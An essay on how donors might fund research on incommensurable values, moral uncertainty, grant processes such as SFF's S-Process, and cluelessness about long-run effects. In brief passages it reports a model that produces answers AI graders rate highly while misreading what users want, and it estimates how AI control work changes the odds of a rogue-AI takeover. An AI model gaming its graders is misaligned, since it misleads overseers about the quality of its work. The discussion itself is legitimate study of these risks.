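AI has recently solved problems that defeated experts for generations. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. They also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces two further results on the gaps between primes. BetaKit reports that Christiano thinks AI-driven advances in mathematics in October 2026 alone surpassed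 those of the previous decade. We can therefore no longer safely assume that AI can't answer a question just because people have argued about it for fifty years.

But people can accept the mathematical proof without trusting Claude's judgement, because Lean has checked it. No program can check a philosophical claim such as Chang's that some options are on a par.

Evidence about work without such a check is less encouraging. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the ordinary work of the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

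Epoch's tasks weren't philosophical, so this is indirect evidence, and models may improve quickly. Grading is also a worry, because people who delegate philosophy to AI will probably use other AI systems to judge the results. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wanted, and is very good at producing answers that AI graders rate highly. Such a model might write the persuasive but mistaken moral arguments that Dai feared.

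Much incommensurability research consists of proofs, such as Doody's result that several plausible principles about choice conflict with one another. AI can already help a great deal with proofs, so a donor has little reason to pay someone to spend two years looking for such theorems by hand. But someone still has to decide which of the conflicting principles to give up, and people disagree about that because their intuitions about the cases differ. Broome and Chang could accept all the same theorems and still disagree about whether a student who changes his mind has made a mistake.

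MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful. They suggest that an AI could earn people's trust through forecasts and answers to hard questions that people can later verify, and that this trust might carry over to subjects where checking is harder. But Hong's results are a reason to test for this first, since a model can lead Epoch's index and still fall short on everyday work.

The order of work that the case for delay assumes is also becoming less realistic. Developers were supposed to secure intent alignment first and then ask trustworthy systems for help with philosophy. But in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano says that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the period of very rapid progress. People would then be relying on AI's judgement about unclear,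 hard-to-check questions before they knew its intentions were good.

A donor could save her money in the meantime. MacAskill expects money and labour to become much more interchangeable as AI approaches human ability, so a million dollars might one day buy far more philosophical work than it does now. This plan depends on someone being able to tell good AI philosophy from bad by then.

### A test for urgency

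All this suggests that a question about values is worth researching now if the answer would change a decision that somebody will make before AI could answer the question, and if the research can finish before that decision.

McCay's benchmark has the strongest case for starting now. Companies will soon decide how far to trust their models' advice on conflicts between values, and they can't settle this just by asking the models. If a model rates a choice as hard, then changes its answer when someone swaps the order of the options, a company has good reason not to rely on it, though the benchmark couldn't prove that a model was a good philosopher. A first version would probably take months. It would also give later AI systems a clearly defined task to improve on, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that well-scoped questions and good data could make AI help available sooner. The main danger is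 that developers would train their models to pass the benchmark, so the people running it would have to keep writing new cases.

Wang's ensemble, a design for an agent that notices when acceptable weights conflict, is urgent only in some settings. Companies already deploy agents that trade one goal against another, so they face decisions about those trade-offs now. But AI can already do much of the programming, so a donor would gain little by paying someone to start early. AI can't supply a range of weights that the people affected accept as legitimate. If a hospital has agreed to work out such a range and use the resulting system, the project is worth funding now. Without a partner like that, a prototype wouldn't change any decision and could wait.

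Work on the theory of parity can mostly wait. An agent could flag the same choices whether the options were on a par or their ranking was vague. The theory matters more to what the agent does next, because Chang would rule out a coin toss between options on a par but allow one if the comparison were vague. But a developer can require a human decision whenever the stakes are high without knowing whether Chang is right. Lifland and colleagues also expect AI to overtake human researchers well before a three-year project on parity would end. If they are badly wrong and AI is still poor at philosophy in 2035, there will be time for such a project to matter, but someone would still have to find a decision that depends on the result.

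## Dividing effort between moral views

How much good a research project does depends partly on what counts as good, and a donor may be unsure about that. Suppose she has $100,000 for either oversight research or incommensurability research, and finds three moral views plausible. On the survival view, a long future for humanity matters most. On the self-rule view, it matters more that people keep deciding for themselves how to live, including when no option is best. On the present-people view, what matters is how well people already alive fare. The table gives her credence in each view (how likely she thinks it is to be correct) and the good each project would do if that view were correct. All the numbers are invented.

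| View | Credence | Oversight research | Incommensurability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.5 | 10 | 2 |
| Self-rule | 0.3 | 4 | 12 |
| Present-people | 0.2 | 5 | 4 |

### Averaging across the views

One rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a given view is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, if that view is right. The donor multiplies each score by her credence in the view and adds up the results:

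- oversight research: 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.2
- incommensurability research: 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.4

One way to act under moral uncertainty is to choose the option with the highest average value across moral views, weighting each view by how likely it is to be correct. MacAskill and Ord (2018) say in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* that philosophers had often suggested this rule but hardly anyone had argued for it. In one of their examples, a doctor named Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. Giving it all to the woman produces 50 units of welfare, giving it all to the chimpanzee produces 100, and splitting it gives each of them 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a person's and that it doesn't count at all. Splitting the drug is therefore worth either 98 or 49, which averages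 73.5, while each of the other options averages 50. Splitting is slightly wrong whichever view is correct, but it avoids a 50% chance of doing something terrible.

MacAskill and Ord defend the rule only where every moral view implies how much better one option is than another, and where the scores of different views are comparable. The average is undefined unless both conditions hold, so the rule doesn't work for a moral view on which the two research projects are incommensurable.

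### Following the most credible view

The donor could avoid averaging by acting on whichever view she finds most credible. Edward Gracely proposed this in one of the earliest modern papers on moral uncertainty, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have since defended a more elaborate version. She finds the survival view most credible, so she would fund oversight research.

But the answer depends on how she counts views. Suppose she notices that the survival view has two versions, whose differences about the far future don't affect this choice, and she gives each a credence of 0.25. The self-rule view is now the most credible at 0.3, so she should switch to incommensurability research, even though she is as confident as before that oversight research is better.

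Gustafsson and Torpman propose treating two theories as one only if the person is certain that they will never differ on what she should do. MacAskill and Ord reply that this makes things worse, because nearly any two versions of a theory differ somewhere. They imagine someone who is 98% sure that benefits to the worse off matter more, but who divides that confidence equally among 98 formulas for how much more. Each formula then gets only 1%, so if she gives the remaining 2% to utilitarianism, it becomes her favourite theory, and she has to act on it despite being 98% sure that it is false.

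Adding up the credence behind each option would solve the counting problem, since oversight research has 70% behind it however she divides the survival view. But neither rule accounts for the stakes. The forum post *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* points out that someone with 51% credence in one theory and 49% in another would have to follow the first even if a thousand times as much were at stake according to the second.

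### Finding a common scale

Taking the stakes into account requires a way to compare them across moral views, which the donor's table assumes. If she triples the self-rule view's scores, to 12 and 36, that view still rates incommensurability research three times as good as oversight research. But the expected scores become 9.6 for oversight research and 12.6 for incommensurability research, which reverses the overall ranking. Any multiplier above 1.75 would reverse it. Nothing within the self-rule view determines whether its scores should be 4 and 12 or 12 and 36, because that depends on how its units compare with those of the other views.

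The donor might look for something that is equally valuable on both views and use it to match their units. This works for Susan, whose two views differ only about whether to add the chimpanzee's welfare to the woman's. It works less well for views that differ more deeply. Suppose that saving a life is three times as important as freeing someone from unjust imprisonment on the survival view, but equally important on the self-rule view. It seems reasonable to match the two views on the value of either act. If the donor matches them on freeing a prisoner, she keeps the original scores and oversight research wins. If she matches them on saving a life, she has to triple the self-rule scores and incommensurability research wins.

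The donor could instead rescale each view's scores so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 1. Tripling a view's scores would then make no difference. But with only two options, this amounts to comparing credences, 0.7 against 0.3. The two projects differ little in value on the present-people view, yet that view now gets as much weight per unit of credence as the views on which the choice matters a lot.

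The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose someone offers the donor a third project, speeding up AI development, which scores −90 on the survival view and 4 on each of the others. The 8-point gap between her original projects is now only 0.08 of the survival view's range. Oversight research averages 0.70 and incommensurability research 0.76, so adding the third project has reversed her ranking of the other two. In this example, the ranking also reverses if she equalises the variance of the scores instead of their range. She could avoid this by applying the method to every possible project, not just those on offer, but she would then have to decide which projects are possible and how much each should count.

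MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) proposes that many theories share a scale of choiceworthiness that is independent of all of them. If so, there is a fact about whether the right multiplier is 1 or 3. The proposal explains how two people could rank everything alike while one thinks far more is at stake. It doesn't tell the donor how to find the multiplier, and she may end up relying on her sense of how serious a wrong would be on each view. But she can work out that her decision changes at 1.75, and if she is confident that the multiplier is lower, she doesn't need to know it exactly.

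Even with an agreed scale, the donor faces the problem philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose she has a credence of 0.001 in a fourth view, on which incommensurability research scores 10,000 and oversight research scores nothing. That view adds 10 points to the expected score of incommensurability research, which is enough to determine which research scores higher, even though she is 99.9% sure the view is false. Longtermism raises a similar worry, since a view on which trillions of future people count can easily outweigh every other view the donor takes seriously.

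### Bargaining between views

Another approach is to imagine an advocate for each moral view and ask what the advocates would agree to. In 2009, Nick Bostrom suggested a "moral parliament" in which each view has delegates in proportion to its credence. Under ordinary majority voting, if 70 of 100 delegates favoured oversight research, they would outvote the other 30 every time. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if an option's chance of winning were proportional to its votes, which gives even a large majority a reason to make deals.

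*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) makes the idea precise by replacing the voting with a version of the Nash bargaining solution. An advocate's gain from a deal is the difference between what she gets under it and what she would get without one. The solution raises each advocate's gain to the power of the credence in her view, multiplies the results, and selects the deal with the highest product.

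In the example, let *x* be the share of the money that goes to oversight research, and assume that each project does good in proportion to its funding. If the money would go unspent without a deal, the advocates should choose the *x* that maximises

(2 + 8*x*)^0.5 × (12 − 8*x*)^0.3 × (4 + *x*)^0.2.

The best value of *x* is about 0.88, so oversight research gets $88,000 and incommensurability research gets $12,000. If the donor triples the self-rule scores, the middle bracket triples for every value of *x* and the best split stays the same, so she doesn't need to put the moral views on a common scale. The fanatical view would also make little difference, because its advocate would have almost no bargaining power.

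The solution does depend on what happens if the talks fail. If each advocate would instead spend her own share of the budget as she liked, the survival and present-people advocates would put $70,000 into oversight research, and the self-rule advocate would put $30,000 into incommensurability research. No other division would be better for all three, so they would stay at 70/30. The moral views themselves don't determine which of these two starting points is right, so the donor has replaced one arbitrary choice with another.

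Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, prefers the version in which each view starts with resources in proportion to its credence. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a donor who splits her giving 60/40 between global health and the long-term future because those are her credences in the two views. Unlike the favourite-theory rule, this approach gives the same result however finely she divides a view. But it isn't obvious why 30% confidence in a view should entitle its advocate to 30% of the money.

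The advocates can often do better by cooperating than by each spending their own share. Someone divided evenly between pro-choice and pro-life views could give half her money to each side's campaigns, but the campaigns would largely cancel out. Advocates for both views would probably prefer to spend all of it on maternal health care. In the research example, the present-people advocate barely cares which project gets her $20,000. She could give it to the self-rule advocate in return for help with a decision about malaria nets, and the division would become 50/50.

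The Happier Lives Institute's example also assumes that neither view favours gambling with donations. That assumption may not hold for small research projects. If $30,000 is too little to hire anyone to work on incommensurability, the self-rule advocate would rather have a 30% chance of the whole $100,000, and the other advocates lose nothing on average by agreeing to the gamble.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have become more favourable to bargaining over time. The 2019 version of *A bargaining theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* tentatively concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness is better, although bargaining is somewhat less prone to fanaticism. The 2024 version compares bargaining with a form of the averaging rule that scales each view's scores according to their structure. Both methods do much of what people hoped a moral parliament would do, and the paper leaves open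 which is better.

### Should a donor hold a portfolio?

Some large funders have divided their budgets in roughly this way for years. Holden Karnofsky named the practice "worldview diversification" in a 2016 essay for the funder now called Coefficient Giving. It means putting substantial resources behind each worldview a funder finds highly plausible. Karnofsky argued, among other things, that returns diminish within each worldview, and that a funder with experience in several areas can change direction more easily if it changes its mind.

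A worldview in this sense includes both factual and moral beliefs, and the two need different treatment. If the donor's three views agreed about what matters and differed only about how likely an AI takeover is, their scores would be in the same units. She could average them and would have no reason to give each view its own budget.

Many longtermists object to portfolios altogether because they think each extra dollar should go wherever it does the most good in expectation, even if the resulting spending is unbalanced. The economist Steven Landsburg made a similar argument about ordinary charity in 1997. A small donor can't solve any of the problems she gives to, so the charity that was the best use of her first $100 is still the best use of her second.

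The objection defeats some common reasons for spreading money. One is that the donor doesn't know which project is best. Suppose she has to guess the colour of cards drawn from a pack that is 70% red and 30% blue. If she always guesses red, she will be right 70% of the time. If she guesses red 70% of the time and blue 30% of the time, she will be right only 58% of the time. Similarly, uncertainty about which research project is best doesn't by itself give her a reason to split her grants.

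A donor also should not spread her money just to be sure of achieving something. Investors diversify because losing all their savings would hurt them more than doubling their savings would help. But the people a grant benefits gain just as much whether or not the donor's other grants fail, so spreading her money to protect her record does not help them.

Diminishing returns are still a reason to divide money between projects despite the objection, since they can change which project is best as the money goes in. Suppose returns are logarithmic, and the expected scores of 7.2 and 5.4 measure the good done by each doubling of a field's budget. A funder who supplied all the money for both fields should then give 57% to oversight research and 43% to incommensurability research. That is a good reason for a movement or a very large foundation to fund both, but it doesn't follow that each member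 should. If others have already put 99% of the money into oversight research, a small donor who accepts these numbers should give everything to incommensurability research.

Bargaining remains defensible for a different reason. The objection assumes that the donor can work out which option is best overall, but if she gives credence to several moral views, she needs a common scale to do that. If she has one and trusts it, she has little need to bargain. If she doesn't, a longtermist who tells her to fund "the best option" is asking her to adopt the longtermist scale. He can still argue that she should give his view more credence, and at 95% a proportional split would give it nearly all the money anyway.

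### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses its S-Process, short for "simulation process", to divide money between evaluators who disagree. According to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), each evaluator draws a curve for every application, showing the value of further funding at each level. The funder draws similar curves for how much to rely on each evaluator. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the basic mechanism as participants taking turns giving to whichever remaining opportunity they value most. The evaluators discuss their disagreements and revise their curves during the round, and the funder can adjust the final grants.

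An evaluator who values a project's first $50,000 highly can therefore fund it even if everyone else thinks it worthless. SFF also creates an artificial evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which uses the average of all the curves, weighted so that each person has equal influence. The process combines separate budgets with averaging. The weighting has to correct for differences in scale, because otherwise an evaluator could gain influence just by using bigger numbers.

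In 2024 SFF added two groups of evaluators with particular values in mind, according to its *S-Process Tracks* (2026). The Freedom Track looks for ways to avoid concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track looks for ways to use AI to empower the disempowered. In 2026 each had three evaluators, and the broader Main Track had six. SFF published estimates of how much each track would distribute, and Manifund reports the results as of mid-October.

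| Source of the recommendation | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track evaluators | $14.97m | $10–20m | $13.49m |
| Freedom Track evaluators | $13.99m | $2–4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness Track evaluators | $1.80m | $2–4m | $8.02m |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $3.58m | None given | $10.40m |

In 2026, SFF made 115 grants totalling $63.13m. Jaan Tallinn provided $34.10m and Dustin Moskovitz, who joined as a second funder that year, provided $29.03m. The Freedom Track's evaluators directed almost half the money, nearly eight times the top of their estimated range. If each moral view had a guaranteed share of the budget, one view's share couldn't have grown like that at the expense of the others. SFF's funders decide how much to trust each evaluator, so the division reflects their judgement of people more than their credences in moral views.

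The track totals are also a poor guide to which values benefited, because evaluators in any track can fund any eligible application. In 2025 the Freedom Track's evaluators recommended $13.99m, but applications that targeted freedom alone received $1.11m from all evaluators combined.

Individual grants from 2025 show how the mixture of methods affects funding. The process recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI, including $676,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, presumably because many evaluators thought well of FAR.AI without making it a top priority. The AI & Democracy Foundation's $195,000 came entirely from the Fairness Track. The Meaning Alignment Institute, which studies how to align AI with human values, got $116,000 from the Fairness Track and $33,000 from the Freedom Track, but nothing from the Main Track or the Synthetic Mean Recommender. If the Synthetic Mean Recommender had decided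 every grant, the institute's work on values might have received nothing from SFF.

The method's results depend on the quality of the curves, which evaluators have trouble drawing. An evaluator from the 2026 round complains in *SFF is very suboptimal* that some colleagues' curves clearly didn't represent their views. One experienced evaluator's curves initially implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7m, and the evaluator changed them after the author disagreed. Someone who may have been that evaluator replied that the figure made more sense in context, but endorsed the post's criticisms. The author guesses that the grants achieve more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same money.

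Mowshowitz, who has taken part four times, found the 2026 round valuable but overstretched, with more than 200 applications and an official time commitment of 30 hours. He says that a single figure for the value of a dollar had to reflect many conflicting considerations, and he sees no obvious way around this. Dividing money between evaluators preserves the differences between them, but each evaluator still has to put their own conflicting values on one scale.

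Separate budgets also allow one evaluator to fund something that another considers harmful. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, can refuse to facilitate a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. According to SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the company asked a panel of outside organisations to review 30–35 disputed proposals in 2026. The panel's opinions aren't binding, although the company at first gave evaluators the impression that the panel could veto grants. Manifund quotes the company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, as saying that the year's process caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that the company did not facilitate some applications that evaluators had recommended.

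Lightcone Commons, a newer platform that Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, uses the same basic process for several funders at once. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their interests, which should leave them more time for the ones they understand. A proposal on incommensurability would need only one evaluator with a budget to like it, but every evaluator might ignore it.

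## When research projects cannot be ranked

Suppose an evaluator has to choose between a project on incommensurability, which would benchmark how models handle hard choices, and a study of how to monitor AI agents. Each costs $30,000, and she can't say that either is better. If she thought them equally good, a $500 discount on the monitoring study should make her choose it. If it doesn't, the small improvement test shows that she didn't think them equally good.

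Someone who cannot rank two research projects may just need to think harder, but the projects may also serve values with no exact exchange rate. Suppose she knows that a monitoring study would prevent 6 units of harm and that a benchmark would protect 5 units of people's control over their own decisions. If any rate from 0.5 to 2 units of harm per unit of control is acceptable, the benchmark is worth as much as preventing between 2.5 and 10 units of harm. Neither project is better, because the monitoring study's 6 units fall within that range.

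Projects can also be impossible to rank when their values are easy to compare. Suppose the correct rate is 1, so the benchmark is worth 5. The monitoring study would prevent 10 units of harm if it worked and none if it failed, but the evidence about whether it would work is thin and conflicting. The evaluator therefore has imprecise credences, meaning that she gives her degree of belief as a range instead of a single number. If her range is 20% to 90%, the study is worth between 2 and 9, and again neither project is better.

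A good trial of the monitoring method could narrow the range of probabilities enough to rank the projects, but no trial could narrow the range of exchange rates. The evaluator can find out which problem she has by asking whether she would still be unable to rank the projects if she knew everything that would follow from each grant. She will often have both problems.

### Cluelessness

The probabilities are hardest to pin down when a donor cares about effects over centuries. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes a simple version of this problem from a complex one. In her simple version, helping an old lady across the road changes which children are born. The actual effects probably won't cancel out, because the sum of many random gains and losses tends to drift away from zero. But for every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century,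 there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The *expected* effects therefore balance, and Greaves thinks we can ignore them. A short reply, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

In complex cases, people have particular reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is malaria nets. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, but how much is hard to tell, and people can reasonably argue either that the world has too many people or that it has too few. These arguments don't mirror each other as the stories about the dictator do, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

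A research grant can have possible benefits and harms that are hard to compare. A published monitoring method might help a company catch a dangerous agent, or it might persuade the company to release an agent it would otherwise have held back. An evaluator who can't weigh these possibilities against each other has no reason to treat them as equally strong.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) applies this to a choice that looks easy. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish, while GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, saved a young child's life for about $4,500. But if the nets changed the risk of human extinction by even a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, that could outweigh the lives they save. Mogensen thinks the evidence is too weak to show whether the nets would raise or lower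 the risk, so on some reasonable probabilities Make-A-Wish does more good. He concludes that a donor who cares only about the total good may not be required to prefer the nets. He admits he can't prove that the range of reasonable probabilities must be this wide, and he is inclined to believe the usual effective altruist rankings anyway, though he doesn't know how to defend them.

Greaves is less sure that the problem is deep. People face the same kind of conflicting, inconclusive reasons when they choose careers or decide whether to have children, and most of them cope. If every such decision paralysed someone, we would think something was wrong with them. Anthony DiGiovanni replies in *Cluelessness* (2026) that people understand everyday choices much better than they understand the far future, and that effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view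 of what helps.

### Effects nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni's own argument is about unawareness. Donors can describe the far future only in broad categories, such as "misaligned AI takes over", which cover very different outcomes, including some they have never imagined. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) adds that the possibilities people do think of are a biased sample, because they notice the ones that interest them or that their friends discuss. DiGiovanni also denies that we can treat the unimagined effects as cancelling out, because each new discovery is evidence about what else we may have missed.

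He illustrates the problem with work on AI control. He estimates that a person's work might change the probability of an AI takeover by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points. The work could raise the risk by making companies complacent, for example. If avoiding a takeover is worth 100 units, the expected value of the work ranges from −1 to +2 units, so it is positive on some permissible estimates and negative on others. If the project also brought a guaranteed benefit of 0.5 units, perhaps by training a student, the range would be −0.5 to +2.5, which still includes both negative and positive values. The benefit would have to exceed 1 unit to make the project clearly good.

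The midpoint of the original range, +0.5, doesn't show that the project is good on balance. Relying on it would mean giving the two ends equal weight, and the evaluator's evidence doesn't support that weighting over any other.

This calculation still assumes that a takeover is worse than the alternative, an assumption DiGiovanni does not make. He divides the future into four possibilities, multiplies the change in each one's probability by its value, and adds the results. In the table, the project cuts the probability of a takeover by the full 2 points, and only the value of a future run by benevolent humans varies.

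| Who or what shapes the future | Change in probability | Value, hopeful estimate | Value, gloomy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −2.0 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fairly benevolent humans | +1.0 points | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| **Net effect of the project** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

On the pessimistic estimate, the project does harm because it succeeds. In another of his examples, the project cuts the probability of a takeover by 0.2 percentage points, and whether the net effect is good or bad depends on what becomes more likely instead. If it is a future run by benevolent humans, the net effect is +0.0010. If it is mostly "anything else", which might include a devastating war, the net effect is −0.0003.

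DiGiovanni says he made the numbers up, and that this is his point, because nobody has grounds for more precise ones. But his conclusion depends on the ends of the ranges, which also need support. With the table's other figures fixed, the project does harm if a future run by benevolent humans is worth less than 1.42, about twice the 0.7 given to a future run by rogue AI. The threshold is that high because the human future gets only half of the probability taken from rogue AI, and most of the rest goes to "anything else", which the table values at zero. An evaluator who cares mainly about people alive today can value the rogue AI future far below 0.7, because a takeover might kill those people.

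### Rules for choosing

To compare the possible rules, suppose the only uncertainty is whether companies that adopt monitoring stay careful. The evaluator's credence that they will ranges from 10% to 90%. The benchmark does a lot of good if they grow careless, because it warns them not to trust their models too much, but it is a slight distraction if they stay careful. She can also fund a training fellowship. All the values are on one scale, so only her imprecise credence makes the projects hard to rank.

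| Option | If companies stay careful | If they grow careless | Expected value at 90% | Expected value at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring study | 12 | −4 | 10.4 | −2.4 |
| Same study, higher price | 11 | −5 | 9.4 | −3.4 |
| Benchmark | −2 | 8 | −1.0 | 7.0 |
| Fellowship | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| No grant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Maximality.** Under the maximality rule, which Mogensen uses, the evaluator drops an option only if another option is better on every permissible estimate. She drops the expensive version of the monitoring study, which is always 1 unit worse than the cheap one, and "no grant", which is always worse than the fellowship. The other three options remain.

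The main objection to the rule is that it excludes too few options. It even keeps the fellowship, although at every probability either the monitoring study or the benchmark is better. Mogensen considers a stricter rule that keeps only options that are best on at least one estimate, but it forbids some preferences for known odds over unknown ones that many people have and that may be reasonable. He also considers judging each option by its lowest expected value, which would select the fellowship. That rule requires people to act as if the worst estimate were correct, and he sees no reason why rational people must be so pessimistic.

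Magnus Vinding objects that under maximality a single contrary estimate is enough to block a ranking. His essay shared second place in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). He suggests grading how strongly the estimates favour one option. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The control project whose value runs from −1 to 2 scores 0.33 against doing nothing. If the bottom of the range is −2 instead, the score falls to zero, so the result depends heavily on endpoints that nobody can locate exactly. The formula also gives the cheap monitoring study only 0.08 against the expensive one, although the cheap one is better at every probability.

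The evaluator could settle on one best-guess probability anyway and choose the option with the highest expected value. At 50%, the monitoring study's expected value is 4 and the benchmark's is 3. At 40%, the monitoring study's falls to 2.4 and the benchmark's rises to 4. Her decision changes at about 46%, and she can't tell from her evidence whether her estimate should be above or below that figure.

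Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, points out that Greaves allows that using a best guess may turn out to be correct, whereas Mogensen calls it the "Naive Response". According to DiGiovanni, Lewis thinks that people's intuitions about which action is better are at least slightly more reliable than chance, and that this is enough to justify choosing by them. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has direct evidence of such reliability for effects on the whole future, and that a slightly reliable intuition is just one more consideration to weigh. Lewis's position is stronger for effects that appear within a few years, because an evaluator can compare her past guesses with what happened.

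A donor could instead use bracketing, which means setting aside the effects she can't assess and deciding on the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops two versions of this idea. In the bottom-up version, she sets aside each person for whom she can't say which option is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else. In the top-down version, she looks for the largest groups of people for whom she can say which option is better overall.

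The two versions can lead to different choices. Suppose a safety standard would reduce Ann's welfare by 1 unit. It would also give 5 units to either Bob or Carol and take 2 from the other, and the probability that Bob is the one who gains could be anything from 10% to 90%. Bob's expected change ranges from −1.3 to 4.3, and so does Carol's. Under the bottom-up version, the donor disregards both of them and rejects the standard because Ann loses. Under the top-down version, she supports it because total welfare would rise by 2 whether Bob or Carol gained.

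*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially, defends the bottom-up version on the grounds that reasons to help come from individual people. The main objection to both versions is that they can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural way of extending bracketing to series of choices prevents these cycles from leading to a sure loss. They also argue that bracketing favours near-term causes over long-term ones. AI safety could still do well if it protects people who are alive now, but bracketing would mostly set aside the enormous future populations in the usual longtermist case. DiGiovanni, one of Kollin's co-authors, doubts that the best-motivated versions will give much guidance, because even malaria nets seem to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

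The evaluator could also choose by lottery among the options she has not ruled out. If she tosses a coin between the monitoring study and the benchmark, the expected value is 4.7 at one end of her range of probabilities and 2.3 at the other. The toss therefore beats the fellowship at every probability in that range, though neither project does so by itself. Elliott Thornley won the competition with an argument based on this fact. Under standard assumptions, if an option is not the best on any estimate, some lottery between other options is better on every estimate. Thornley concludes that even someone with imprecise credences can justifiably rule some options out.

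Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, doubts that such a person has to prefer the lottery. He also thinks being best on one estimate is very weak support for an option that may look terrible on others. Another problem is that if the coin selects the monitoring study, the evaluator still doesn't rank it above the fellowship, so only her earlier plan gives her a reason to fund it. She could avoid this by giving half the money to each project. If each did good in proportion to its funding, the expected values would be the same as for the coin toss, but half a grant is often too little to hire anyone.

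Lotteries are more useful as a guard against habit. An evaluator who picks "arbitrarily" between unranked projects may pick the familiar technical one every time, and over fifty grants this would amount to a policy she never chose. A draw would prevent that. She should remove the clearly worse options and set the odds before the draw.

### Permission to ignore AI safety

If the ranges are as wide as DiGiovanni believes, maximality permits almost anything. A donor could fund oversight research, Make-A-Wish or nothing. Mogensen expects that work on far-future risks, including AI, would not be obligatory. Many people will see this as proof that something is wrong with the rule or the ranges.

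DiGiovanni replies that a precise number would be arbitrary, and that people can't simply see which grant has the better consequences across the whole future. He also denies that his conclusion makes everything pointless. It gives a donor no more reason to abandon AI safety than to support it, and other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide her.

This reply is a good answer to anyone who insists on a single number, but a donor can reject that and still use a narrower range. DiGiovanni quotes Greaves and MacAskill, who don't think any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. The disagreement is therefore about how wide the range should be. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that it is unclear at what point a person's understanding becomes too coarse for her to trust her best guess.

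The widest ranges would prevent comparisons within AI safety as well as between causes, which is harder to accept than permission to ignore AI safety. On the gloomy estimate in the table of four futures, a project that shifted each probability half as far would do half the harm. Under maximality, a donor who took that estimate seriously therefore couldn't rank a control method above a similar one that worked half as well. An evaluator who is confident that the more effective method is better has a reason to exclude the gloomy estimate, though DiGiovanni would ask what that confidence is based on.

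The dispute is still open. The competition attracted 76 essays in August 2026, but the judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, had not significantly changed their minds and did not award the top prize of up to $50,000. The dispute could eventually affect grants. According to *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, the arguments could in principle influence the priorities of the funder Macroscopic, though the bar for this is high.

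### What a funder can still do

An evaluator can remove dominated projects, which are worse than some single alternative on every permissible estimate. The expensive version of the monitoring study is one example. Asking whether each project is clearly better than doing nothing isn't enough, because only the fellowship passes that test, yet it is neither better nor worse than the monitoring study.

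She should also consider grants together, because she can miss good pairs if she reviews applications one by one. Separately, the monitoring study and the benchmark each have an expected value with no definite sign, so she might decline both. But if she can afford both and their effects add up, together they produce 10 units if companies stay careful and 4 if companies don't. Mogensen discusses a similar case from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which someone may decline two bets one after the other although taking both would guarantee a profit of $5.

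A pilot study can be worth funding even when no project is best. Suppose a pilot costing 1 unit would reveal whether companies stay careful. The evaluator would then fund either the monitoring study or the benchmark, depending on the result, and end up with 11 or 7 units. The expected value is 10.6 at one end of her range and 7.4 at the other. At every permissible probability, running the pilot first is better than every option in the table. If the pilot cost more than 1.2 units, it would no longer beat the monitoring study at 90%.

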